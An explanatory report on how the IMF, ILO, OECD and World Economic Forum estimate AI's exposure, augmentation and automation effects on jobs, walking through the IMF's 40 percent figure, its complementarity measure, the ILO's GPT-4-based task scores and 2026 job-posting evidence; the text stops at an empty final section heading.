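# How the IMF, ILO, OECD and World Economic Forum assess whether AI will augment or automate work

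## What the four institutions are trying to measure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Economic Forum (WEF) all publish widely quoted figures on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect employment. All four try to distinguish automation from augmentation. Automation means that AI does a task, or most of an occupation's tasks, in place of a person. Augmentation means that AI does or speeds up some tasks while a person stays in the job and does the rest. The four bodies use different methods and count different things, so readers need to know what each percentage counts before comparing them.

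### Who publishes the figures

The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty, advises them on economic policy, and answers to its 191 member countries. The ILO is the United Nations agency for labour, and the only UN agency that employers and workers govern alongside governments, as the global union federation IndustriALL explains in *The role of the ILO*. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, which fund most of its work and whose representatives sit on its Council and appoint its Secretary-General. The WEF, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, is a Swiss non-profit foundation rather than an intergovernmental body. It has its own board of trustees, and its members are large companies.

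The documents behind the figures also differ in standing. The IMF's best-known estimate comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff discussion note by eight economists. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, authorised its distribution, but the IMF attributes the views in it to the authors, not to itself, its Executive Board or its management. The IMF publishes such notes to invite comment and debate.

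ILO working papers have the same status. The ILO describes them as "research in progress" and leaves responsibility for the opinions with the authors, who need not be ILO staff. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), for example, has three authors, two of whom work for the World Bank. "The IMF estimates" or "the ILO finds" therefore often refers to the work of a few named researchers. In those cases, no member government has endorsed the number, though that is no reason to doubt the research.

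The OECD's main source is its annual *Employment Outlook*. OECD staff write the report and the Secretary-General takes responsibility for it, but its conclusions do not commit member governments. The WEF publishes its *Future of Jobs Report* under its own name, though most of the numbers in it are large employers' answers to a questionnaire.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists at the IMF and the ILO treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that a new technology takes over or speeds up particular tasks in the bundle. Others had already studied earlier waves of automation this way. Official statistics describe occupations in much the same terms. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as "a set of tasks and duties" that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and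 duties are very similar.

ISCO-08 is the international classification of occupations that lets researchers count accountants in Brazil and Britain on the same basis. It has four levels. Professionals (group 2) include business and administration professionals (24), who include finance professionals (241), who include accountants (2411). The most detailed level has 436 groups, but the level a study can use depends on the national data. Cazzaniga and colleagues used all 436 groups for five countries and 130 broader groups for India. Their comparison of 142 countries uses only two-digit groups, such as group 24, so an accountant and a public relations officer fall into the same group and get the same score.

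For detail on what people in an occupation do all day, most researchers turn to O*NET, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, along with the abilities, skills and working conditions that go with each occupation. The data are American. Researchers who apply them elsewhere have to assume that a clerk in Lagos does roughly what a clerk in Ohio does. (The ILO's current index, which starts from Polish task lists, is an exception, though it has to make a similar assumption about Poland.)

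With a list of occupations and a list of what each involves, the calculation usually runs like this:

1. Take the tasks of an occupation, or the abilities it calls for, such as oral comprehension or inductive reasoning.
2. Score how far AI could do each one. The scores may come from experts, from workers, from the text of patents, or from an AI model that rates the tasks itself.
3. Average the scores into one number for the occupation, often with more weight on the tasks that matter most to it.
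4. Choose a cut-off, label the occupations above it "exposed", and add up the people who work in them.

If task $i$ in occupation $o$ has score $s_{io}$ and weight $w_{io}$, and the weights add up to one, the occupation's exposure is $E_o = \sum_i w_{io}s_{io}$. The exposed share of employment is the number of workers in occupations where $E_o$ is above the cut-off, divided by all workers. IMF researchers also measure complementarity, which is how likely AI is to support workers rather than replace them, given an occupation's setting and skill needs. ILO researchers also look at how much the task scores vary within an occupation.

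If accountants score above the cut-off, every accountant in the country counts as exposed, including those who spend their time on the tasks AI cannot do. So a finding that ten percent of jobs are exposed does not mean that AI can do ten percent of the work.

The OECD and the WEF rely more on expert opinion and surveys, but the WEF also needs the same kind of job classifications and employment data as the IMF and ILO. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, its staff adapted their list of jobs from O*NET, matched it to ISCO-08, and multiplied employers' expected growth rates by ILO counts of employees. The WEF therefore scales up employers' expectations, whereas the IMF and ILO researchers scale up a judgement about technology.

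Cazzaniga and colleagues define "exposure" as the overlap between what AI applications do and the human abilities an occupation requires, which leaves open whether the worker gains or loses. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief by three ILO economists and two university researchers, first defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which AI can substitute for people in specific tasks. The brief then acknowledges that the field has no shared definition: some researchers treat exposure as a risk of automation, some as potential for augmentation, and some simply as potential for change. Below, it means only how far AI could be applied to an occupation's tasks or abilities.

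Different measures can give opposite answers about who is most exposed. The brief reports how exposure correlates with wages under seven measures. Frey and Osborne's 2017 measure has a correlation of −0.56, so low-paid occupations look most exposed. The measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose approach the IMF authors adopted, has a correlation of +0.54, so well-paid occupations look most exposed. The ILO's first index, from 2023, has a correlation of +0.28. Some of the reversal reflects a change in technology rather than method. Frey and Osborne's experts gave their views before generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) arrived, and they assumed that most creative and non-routine mental work would stay beyond the reach of automation.

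### Three questions that are often run together

Assessing how AI will affect work involves three questions: whether AI can do a given task, whether a job survives once AI has taken some of its tasks, and whether employers as a whole end up wanting more workers or fewer. People confuse these questions, but an exposure score is direct evidence only about the first.

Whether a job survives depends on which tasks AI takes over and which remain. Cazzaniga and colleagues compare judges with clerical workers, who are both highly exposed because AI has become good at analysing text. Society is unlikely at present to let AI make court rulings unsupervised, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers have much less of this protection. The assessment also depends on whether it describes a task or a whole job. If AI drafts the standard passages of a report and an analyst does the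 rest, AI has automated the drafting and augmented the analyst.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks matters in practice. Gmyrek and colleagues cite US research by Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that demand for labour falls as the average exposure of workers' tasks increases, but rises when exposure varies more across those tasks. This makes sense if workers can shift their time to the tasks AI does badly, which they can't do when AI does all their tasks about equally well.

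Even if AI augments every job and automates none, employers could want more workers or fewer. A hypothetical firm writes 100 reports a month at one hour each, so it needs 100 hours of work. AI cuts the time per report to 0.6 hours, but a person still works on every report.

| Reports per month | Hours needed with AI | Compared with the original 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 fewer |
| 150 | 90 | 10 fewer |
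| about 167 | 100 | no change |
| 200 | 120 | 20 more |

If ten analysts shared the original work equally, 150 reports would need nine analysts and 200 would need twelve. The technology and the exposure score are the same in both cases. At 150 reports, the firm either cuts everyone's hours or lets someone go. The analyst who goes, or the graduate whom the firm never hires, is displaced even though AI has only augmented the occupation. The break-even point is 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167 reports, so orders must rise by 67 percent to offset a 40 percent saving in time.

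Whether orders rise that far depends largely on price. Suppose the analysts' time is the firm's only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, so the price of a report drops by 40 percent. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders grow when the price falls by one percent. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, orders become $100 \times 0.6^{-\varepsilon}$ and the hours needed become $100 \times 0.6^{1-\varepsilon}$, so hours grow only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Orders reach 150 reports with an elasticity of about 0.8 and 200 with about 1.4. If the firm keeps half the saving as profit, or spends that half on the AI, the price falls by only 20 percent, and the elasticity has to be about 2.3 to keep everyone in work.

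One firm's orders can also be misleading, because some of the 100 extra reports may be orders it won from a slower competitor, whose analysts then have less to do. Employment in the occupation depends on the total number of reports that customers buy from all firms.

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand for some of the jobs that AI complements. They also note that AI could raise productivity and incomes across the economy, which would increase demand for most types of labour. Their exposure figures don't include either effect.

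### Why an exposure share does not forecast job losses

The ILO brief states that exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses". The ILO also warned in its own name, in a news release, that these measures, taken alone, are not predictions of job losses or other labour market outcomes.

Firms have to buy equipment, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before an AI capability changes anyone's job, and the pace will differ from country to country. Even when AI could do a task, a person may keep doing it because the system is expensive and the person's wage is low. The scores don't include wages or prices, so a task that is barely worth automating can get the same score as one that would repay the investment in a month.

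An exposure share also leaves out work that does not exist yet. Researchers score a list of today's tasks and assume that neither the list nor the size of each sector will change. For this reason, Cazzaniga and colleagues regard their results as more relevant to the short and medium term. The lists do change slowly. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, the August 2026 release updated the task ratings of 205 occupations and added emerging tasks for 49. A study that uses an older release will miss those tasks, and no release covers occupations that do not exist yet.

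These omissions push in different directions, so a reader can't treat the exposed share as an upper limit on job losses. Slow adoption, high costs and new work suggest that losses will fall short of the exposed share. But jobs can also disappear from occupations that score low. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices moved to computers, even though nobody had built a machine to clean typebars and align keys. Losses can also spread between occupations. Accountants and paralegals who lose their jobs may look for work in auditing or compliance and compete with the people already there, and an occupation's own score doesn't reflect that pressure. Demand can push employment either way, as the example of the firm and its reports illustrates.

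## The IMF's estimate that 40 percent of jobs are exposed

In January 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that almost 40 percent of workers worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, were in occupations with high exposure to AI. They also tried to distinguish the workers AI would probably help from those it might replace, using an existing measure of exposure and a newer measure of complementarity. The meaning of the 40 percent figure depends a good deal on how they combined the two.

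### Scoring exposure

The exposure scores come from the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. They took ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities from O*NET. Crowdsourced ratings gave them a score for how closely each application relates to each ability. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, the working paper behind the IMF's complementarity measure, give oral comprehension as an example: it scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, $A_j$. The exposure of occupation $i$ is then a weighted average over the abilities it needs:

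$$\text{AIOE}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{ji} I_{ji}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{ji} I_{ji}}$$

An ability counts for more if it is common in the occupation (prevalence, $L$) and if the work depends on it (importance, $I$). For example, a hypothetical occupation might need only two abilities, one with an exposure of 6 and a combined weight of 12, the other with an exposure of 2 and a weight of 4. The occupation's score is the weighted average, (6 × 12 + 2 × 4) ÷ (12 + 4) = 5.

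A high score means that an occupation draws on abilities that resemble what AI does. The score isn't based on tests of whether AI could do the work. The index also covers only "narrow" AI, which includes language models and image generators but excludes both software that can think and act on its own and AI combined with robots.

### Scoring complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues wanted to identify occupations in which society would be reluctant to let AI work unsupervised. They picked 11 of O*NET's 57 "work contexts", which describe the physical and social conditions of a job, and added its "job zone", a five-level rating of how much education, training and experience an occupation needs. They grouped these 12 items into six components.

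| Component | What goes into it | Why a person might stay in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | A jury or a patient responds to a human speaker |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes; for others' health | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work; physical closeness to others | AI would need advanced and costly machinery |
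| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom of decisions; frequency of decisions | Human oversight matters more when mistakes are grave |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); how unstructured the work is | Unstructured work is hard to codify |
| Skills | Job zone | Long training leaves room to teach people to use AI |

Each context has a value from 0 to 100, and the authors multiply the job zone by 20 to put it on a similar scale. To get complementarity, θ, they average the items within each component, average the six components, and divide by 100. Because they average twice, the job zone makes up a sixth of θ, while the consequence of errors makes up an eighteenth.

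They then use θ to mark exposure down:

$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times \left(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{\min})\right)$$

| Occupation | θ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest θ (hand cutters and trimmers) | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Median θ | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Highest θ (oral and maxillofacial surgeons) | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The adjustment lowers an occupation's exposure by just under half at most, which is enough to change the ranking. An occupation with an exposure of 0.9 and the maximum θ drops to about 0.48, below one with an exposure of 0.6 and the minimum θ, which stays at 0.6. Managers and clerical workers, for example, start out about equally exposed, but clerical workers end up with the highest adjusted scores of any broad group.

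### From scores to shares of workers

Cazzaniga and colleagues derived the 40 percent by splitting occupations at the median of each measure, not by using this formula. They class occupations above the median on exposure as "high exposure" and divide them into high and low complementarity. They put those below the exposure median into a single low-exposure group, because complementarity matters little in a job where AI has little use.

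| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure | Low-complementarity part of the exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% | 55% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% | 69% |

A smaller share of workers in poorer countries are exposed, but the last column, which is simple division, shows that a larger share of those exposed are in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people than to support them. Across low-income countries, the share of all workers in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group ranges from 1.4 to 33 percent. The IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (2025) rates about 40 percent of jobs in Singapore as highly complementary to AI, compared with 3 percent in Laos.

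Judges and clerical workers are both above the median for exposure, but judges are also above the median for complementarity, while clerical workers are mostly below it. Similarly, lawyers and telemarketers have about the same exposure, but AI can easily take over much of a telemarketer's work, such as describing products and recording customers' details.

Women are more exposed than men in five of the six countries for which the IMF researchers had detailed data. In the US, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men work in high-exposure occupations. India is the exception, because so many Indian women work in agriculture. Women's exposed jobs are split about evenly between high and low complementarity, so Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that women face both greater risks and greater opportunities.

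Education makes more difference to workers' opportunities from AI than to their risks. In the UK, 36 percent of graduates are in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, not far above the 26 percent of workers who left education after middle school or earlier. But over half of graduates are in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs, compared with 17 percent of the least educated. Similarly, the jobs at risk are spread fairly evenly across income levels, while the jobs that AI may support are concentrated among high earners.

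Cazzaniga and colleagues separately modelled how AI would change incomes in the UK, assuming that firms adopt it to its full potential and that workers' share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2014. If AI strongly supports high-complementarity occupations but does little else for productivity, low-income workers lose 2 percent of their total income and top earners gain almost 8 percent. Everyone gains only if AI also adds close to 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of workers' productivity over the first ten years, in which case incomes rise by 2 percent at the bottom and almost 14 percent at the top. High earners gain the most in every scenario because they own most of the assets. Because the model assumes the fall in workers' share, its results show who would bear the displacement and who would be compensated for it, but they are not evidence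 of how much displacement to expect.

### A ranking presented as a head count

In October 2023, Pizzinelli and colleagues warned that the Felten index is "not apt to provide a headline figure", because it ranks occupations against each other and cannot establish how many workers are exposed. They had the same reservation about θ, and thought attempting an absolute number "would not be prudent at this stage". Three months later, all five of them and three co-authors put "almost 40 percent" in the summary of the IMF note.

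The warning was justified, because a median cut-off counts half of all occupations as highly exposed no matter what AI can do. If AI were half as good at everything, every occupation's score would halve, but the order would stay the same and the estimate would still be 40 percent. The figure measures only the share of people who work in the higher-scoring half of occupations.

The share of workers counted as exposed also depends heavily on the cut-off. Almost 70 percent of UK workers, 60 percent of US workers and 41 percent of Brazilian workers are exposed if the cut-off is the median. Pizzinelli and colleagues also report that 40 percent of UK workers, almost 30 percent of US workers and less than 15 percent of Brazilian workers are in the top fifth of occupations by exposure. Neither cut-off is more correct. Cazzaniga and colleagues themselves used the top 30 percent of scores in their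 model of the UK, to make the results comparable with past episodes of automation.

They acknowledge the problem in the body of the note, writing that both measures "offer only a relative interpretation", and defend the grouping as a way to show broad differences between occupations. This seems a fair defence of comparisons between countries. Britain is more exposed than Brazil with either cut-off, and it is informative that advanced economies have more than twice the exposed share of low-income countries. But the defence does little to justify the 40 percent figure on its own, and the caveat is missing from the summary, where most readers will see the number.

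Even some of the comparisons between countries depend on how the two measures are combined. On the median split, 33 percent of workers in advanced economies are at risk, against 24 percent in emerging markets. But Pizzinelli and colleagues found that on the C-AIOE, which uses the same two scores, the two rich countries in their sample score nearly the same as Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, and only India scores much lower.

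### How solid is the complementarity measure?

The working paper acknowledges that the 11 contexts were chosen by judgement. It leaves out others that could seem just as relevant, such as dealing with external customers or working in a team. It does show that no single component dominates θ and that the six components do not all measure the same thing. But these checks only test how θ is built, and can't establish whether employers keep people on in occupations with a high θ.

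The skills component seems especially questionable. It treats long training as an advantage because occupations that require it can add AI to the curriculum. But Cazzaniga and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped less experienced and lower-skilled staff the most and experts very little. That study compares workers within one occupation, so it doesn't refute a claim about differences between occupations. Still, if AI can replace expertise, years of training may protect people less than θ implies.

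Protection could also wear off as people come to trust AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues allow for this with a weight, $w$, between 0 and 1:

$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times \left(1 - w(\theta_i - \theta_{\min})\right)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the original formula. At $w = 0.5$ the multiplier for the best-protected occupation rises from 0.53 to about 0.77, and at $w = 0$ the protection is gone. Norms could also become stricter if AI proves unreliable or the public turns against it. They may also differ between countries. For example, where doctors are scarce, patients may welcome a consultation with an AI system that people elsewhere would refuse.

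Changing the weight $w$ does not affect the published shares, because it moves no occupation across the median. Judges would therefore remain in the high-complementarity group even if courts began to accept rulings by AI. Someone would have to rescore the contexts to capture such a change.

The two IMF papers also classify surgeons differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues put them in the low-exposure half, with the highest complementarity of any occupation. Cazzaniga and colleagues list them with lawyers and judges as an example of high exposure and high complementarity, and do not explain the difference. It may come from the conversion of US job codes to ISCO-08, which groups surgeons with other specialist doctors, since the researchers average the scores of US occupations that share an international code. Or Cazzaniga and colleagues may have picked a loose example. Surgeons are too few to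 affect the totals, but their case shows that an occupation near the cutoff can be "exposed" in one table and not in another.

Both papers apply American job descriptions to every country. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the classification already separates workers who use different equipment. For example, it classes someone in a factory with hardly any machinery as a manufacturing labourer, not a machine operator. This argument works better for factories than for offices, where two clerks may have the same title but very different access to computers. The ILO has evidence that tasks differ between countries, and it separates augmentation from automation by looking at tasks, without a measure like θ.

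### Georgieva's warnings and the 2026 hiring data

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, brought the estimate to a much wider audience, starting with a blog post in January 2024. By January 2026 she was warning of an AI "tsunami" and its effect on entry-level jobs. At the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on October 12, 2026, she called it "a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). She also warned there that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital.

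Her main concern was for young people. Fore (2026) reports in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* that she argued new workers normally start in routine jobs and rise from there, and asked what happens if those jobs are gone. The 2024 note has some support for this. In Brazil and the UK, graduates have often moved from low- to high-complementarity jobs in their twenties and thirties, so losing the clerical jobs at the start of that path could hurt people whose later careers AI would have helped. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, told the same audience that demand for first jobs after graduation was falling. The share of Singapore's graduates who found full-time work dropped from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025, though that figure alone doesn't show how much AI contributed to the drop.

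In Bangkok, Georgieva also called it a myth that AI is shrinking demand for people. She said it is shifting demand for now, but that this may change. She added that AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforce if countries across the region adopt it evenly, as reported in AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

Three days later, in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) repeated the 40 and 60 percent figures and wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. She also cited IMF research in which employer demand fell by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific, which at first seems to contradict that statement.

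The research is a chapter of the IMF's October 2026 economic outlook for the region. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the chapter, describes the method. IMF economists collected about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies, month by month up to April 2026, and sorted occupations using the exposure measure from the 2023 working paper. They compared postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, and controlled for whether people could do the work from home. Postings for the two groups moved almost together until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2024 and 2025, postings for the more exposed occupations fell behind by nearly 10 percent.

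So the fall is relative to less exposed occupations. If postings for those grew by 20 percent, exposed occupations could be 10 percent behind and still have 8 percent more postings than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Postings also measure hiring rather than employment. A firm that stops replacing people who leave will advertise less long before its headcount changes much, and people looking for work will notice first. The finding is therefore compatible with a labour market that looks healthy overall and with Georgieva's concern about the young.

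According to Lee, the IMF's economists observed that the gap opened when AI could handle tasks of about an hour but did not widen further once it could handle tasks that take a day. They concluded that AI is changing work more than eliminating it. This is encouraging, but the gap may also have stopped widening because most firms had yet to reorganise around the newer systems. Only about 6 percent of firms in the data asked for AI skills. Those firms increased their hiring faster than others, although this may be because fast-growing firms are more likely to take up AI. About 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and the economists found no visible flow towards less exposed jobs.

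Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who presented the work in Bangkok, gave programming as an example of an exposed occupation and work that relies on relationships with business partners as a less exposed one. Kirti said employers still want people in the exposed jobs but increasingly want them to have AI skills. *IMF談亞洲徵才* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the talk, lists three kinds of AI skills: basic AI literacy for everyday work, specialised skills such as writing prompts and running AI agents, and the ability to connect AI with a company's own data and knowledge.

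This is better evidence than the 40 percent estimate because it concerns what employers did. It also gives the exposure ranking some support, since hiring weakened in the occupations that the index identified as exposed. However, comparing jobs within an industry controls for a slump across the whole industry, but not for one that affects programmers in particular for reasons unrelated to AI. 林 also cites a warning by Asian Development Bank researchers that online postings over-represent formal, urban and more digital employers, which matters in a region with many informal workers. And comparing occupations by exposure alone does not test θ, which is supposed to distinguish augmentation from automation.

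Georgieva expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. She asks governments to teach people the cognitive, creative and technical skills to use AI, to maintain unemployment insurance and retraining for people who lose their jobs, and to let firms hire flexibly. She also wants tax systems that neither favour automation too much nor hold it back.

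## The ILO's task scores and its finding that augmentation is more likely

ILO researchers score each task in an occupation rather than measuring complementarity. They expect automation if AI could do nearly all of the tasks and augmentation if it could do only a few. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond used this method in *Generative AI and jobs* (August 2023) and predicted that the "overwhelming effect" of generative AI would be to augment occupations rather than automate them.

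### Scoring tasks with GPT-4

The ILO used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to score more than 3,000 task descriptions from ISCO-08. For each task, GPT-4 returned a number between 0 (AI can't automate the task) and 1 (AI can do it without a person), with a short justification. For primary school teachers, it gave lesson planning 0.60 and keeping discipline 0.15.

The researchers repeated the request 100 times for each of five tasks, and the answers varied little. GPT-4 was therefore consistent, but not necessarily accurate. The researchers suspected that its scores were too high because its training data probably included earlier automation studies that had overstated what machines would soon do.

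They then calculated each occupation's mean score and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Every task got the same weight, because ISCO-08 does not record how much time each one takes. Two invented occupations show how the test works:

| | Task scores | Mean | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 0.80, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.04 | Automation potential |
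| Occupation B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Augmentation potential |

AI could do most of the work in each of occupation A's tasks. Occupation B has one task that AI could do just as well, but the other three still need a person. The researchers called occupations that fell between these two patterns "the big unknown".

Clerical work stood out. GPT-4 rated 24 percent of clerical tasks as highly exposed (above 0.75) and another 58 percent as moderately exposed (0.5 to 0.75). Because richer countries have more clerical jobs, automation potential rises steeply with national income, while augmentation potential changes much less:

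| Share of employment, 2023 | Automation potential | Augmentation potential |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3% | 13% |
| High-income countries | 5.5% | 13.4% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 10.4% |

Women hold a large share of clerical jobs. In high-income countries, 7.8 percent of employed women were in occupations with automation potential, compared with 2.9 percent of men.

Worldwide, jobs with augmentation potential outnumber those with automation potential by almost six to one, but this ratio excludes the "big unknown", the category of jobs that could go either way. The 2023 paper put that category at 8.6 percent of employment, while its 2025 successor gives the 2023 figure as 16.2 percent and does not explain the difference. If all these jobs moved into the automation category, its share would rise from 2.3 percent to either 10.9 percent, which is close to the augmentation share, or 18.5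 percent, which is well above it.

The finding also sounded more positive when others summarised it. *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, a summary by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), describes the main effect as "potential changes to the quality of jobs", notably how intense the work is and how much autonomy workers have. Such changes could make jobs worse, but the title describes them as a likely improvement.

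### What changed in the 2025 index

The researchers' next index added human judgement. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, and built the new scores in five steps:

1. They sampled 2,861 tasks from Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08.
2. They asked 1,640 people employed in Poland to rate how far generative AI could automate tasks from their broad occupational group. After removing unusable answers, they had 52,558 ratings.
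3. A panel of experts reviewed 608 of the tasks and could propose a different score.
4. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, weighed the workers' scores against the experts' and settled on a final one. The models then adjusted the other 2,253 tasks to match.
5. The researchers gave an AI model these results as examples and had it score the tasks in ISCO-08. They reviewed by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since 2023.

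AI models therefore still produce the final scores, but human ratings now guide them. The workers' ratings are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number, because half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5 percent of the tasks they did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. They gave welding an average score of 0.43, even though a chatbot can't weld, and the experts cut this to 0.05. The experts also raised some scores, such as the one for estimating a household budget, which went from 0.37 to 0.64.

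The researchers chose experts who knew about labour markets rather than AI design, because technologists tend to overestimate how easily workplaces can adopt new tools. This choice may introduce the opposite bias, since people outside the field can be slow to notice what new models can do.

Four exposure gradients replaced the split between automation, augmentation and the big unknown. With $\mu$ for an occupation's mean score and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, the rules are:

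| Gradient | Mean | Condition on spread | Example ($\mu$, $\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $\mu \geq 0.6$ | $\mu - \sigma \geq 0.5$ | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| 3 | $0.5 \leq \mu < 0.6$ | $\mu + \sigma \geq 0.5$ | Translators (0.59, 0.11) |
| 2 | $0.4 \leq \mu < 0.5$ | $\mu + \sigma \geq 0.5$ | Graphic designers (0.49, 0.09) |
| 1 | $\mu < 0.4$ | $\mu + \sigma \geq 0.5$ | Shop sales assistants (0.38, 0.16) |

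Gradient 4 closely matches the old automation category, and gradient 1 closely matches the old augmentation category. Invented occupation A would be in gradient 4 and invented occupation B in gradient 1. Occupations that meet none of these conditions count as having minimal or no exposure.

The rules classify some jobs oddly. Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean score of only 0.28, but their scores vary so much ($\sigma$ = 0.23) that they just qualify for gradient 1, and the index counts them among the jobs with augmentation potential. It leaves out telecommunications engineering technicians, who have a higher mean of 0.45, because their scores hardly vary ($\sigma$ = 0.04) and they therefore count as minimally exposed, even though AI might help them a little with everything they do.

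The IMF researchers class judges as highly exposed to AI but well protected, while the ILO index gives them a mean score of 0.31 and does not count them as exposed. The IMF bases exposure on whether a job draws on abilities that AI also has, and the ILO bases it on whether AI could do the job's tasks. Much of what the IMF treats as protection from AI therefore appears in the ILO index as low exposure.

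### One in four workers

About 24 percent of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, and 3.3 percent are in gradient 4. The exposed share is 34 percent in high-income countries, 25 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 percent in low-income countries. The gap between women and men is widest at the top of the scale:

| Share of employment, 2025 | Women | Men |
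|---|---|---|
| World, gradient 3 | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| World, gradient 4 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| High-income countries, any gradient | 41% | 28% |
| High-income countries, gradient 4 | 9.6% | 3.5% |

Gmyrek and colleagues describe their 2025 global estimates as lower than those of 2023, but this depends on which figure is used for the 2023 "big unknown" category. The three 2023 categories add up to 31.5 percent of employment with the larger figure and 23.9 percent with the smaller one, which is almost exactly the same as the 2025 total.

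The average occupation's score also barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, although some scores moved considerably. Clerical scores fell because two years of experience had shown that people still had to do much of the work in tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, which GPT-4 had scored as high as 0.9 in 2023. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and several financial and software occupations because AI models could now handle images, audio and video, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

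The scores for the most exposed group of occupations fell between the two studies even though AI improved. The fall reflects a correction to the earlier scores, so comparing the two indices is a poor way to measure how fast exposure is growing. The 2025 scores are also based on AI as it stood at the start of that year, and don't account for its move from hour-long to day-long tasks, which the IMF's economists discuss in their work on Asian job postings.

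### Where augmentation ends and automation begins

The 2025 paper stresses that occupations in gradients 1 to 3 include tasks that AI can't take over, which act as a buffer against full automation. But the rule for gradient 3 does not test for such a buffer. Any occupation with a mean score of at least 0.5 satisfies $\mu + \sigma \geq 0.5$, even if all its tasks have the same score. Librarians have a spread of only 0.04 but are in gradient 3, which is officially labelled "high task variability".

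*Disruption without Dividend?*, the March 2026 paper by Gmyrek and colleagues, draws the line elsewhere. It uses the same index but treats gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation, and gradients 3 and 4 as facing the higher risk of automation. This changes the balance considerably:

| Grouping | Automation | Augmentation | Augmented jobs per automated job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 categories, without the big unknown | 2.3% | 13% | 5.7 |
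| 2025 index, gradient 4 against 1–3 | 3.3% | 20.5% | 6.2 |
| 2026 paper, gradients 3–4 against 1–2 | about 8% | about 17% | about 2 |
| 2025 index, high-income countries, gradients 3–4 against 1–2 | 17.3% | about 17% | about 1 |

The 2026 row covers 135 countries with two-thirds of the world's employment, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Most of the difference, however, comes from moving gradient 3. After that move, augmentation is still the more common outcome worldwide, but in high-income countries augmentation and automation are about equally common.

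Evidence from freelance work favours the 2026 boundary. According to the 2026 paper, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand collapsed after ChatGPT's launch for the work that AI could most easily replace, particularly writing and translation. Authors and translators are both in gradient 3. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that postings for tasks prone to automation, such as writing and coding, fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work. But clients can drop a freelancer when a short contract ends, while companies usually take longer to cut permanent staff. Employees may therefore see the same effect later, or a smaller one.

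### Why the scores fit poorer countries less well

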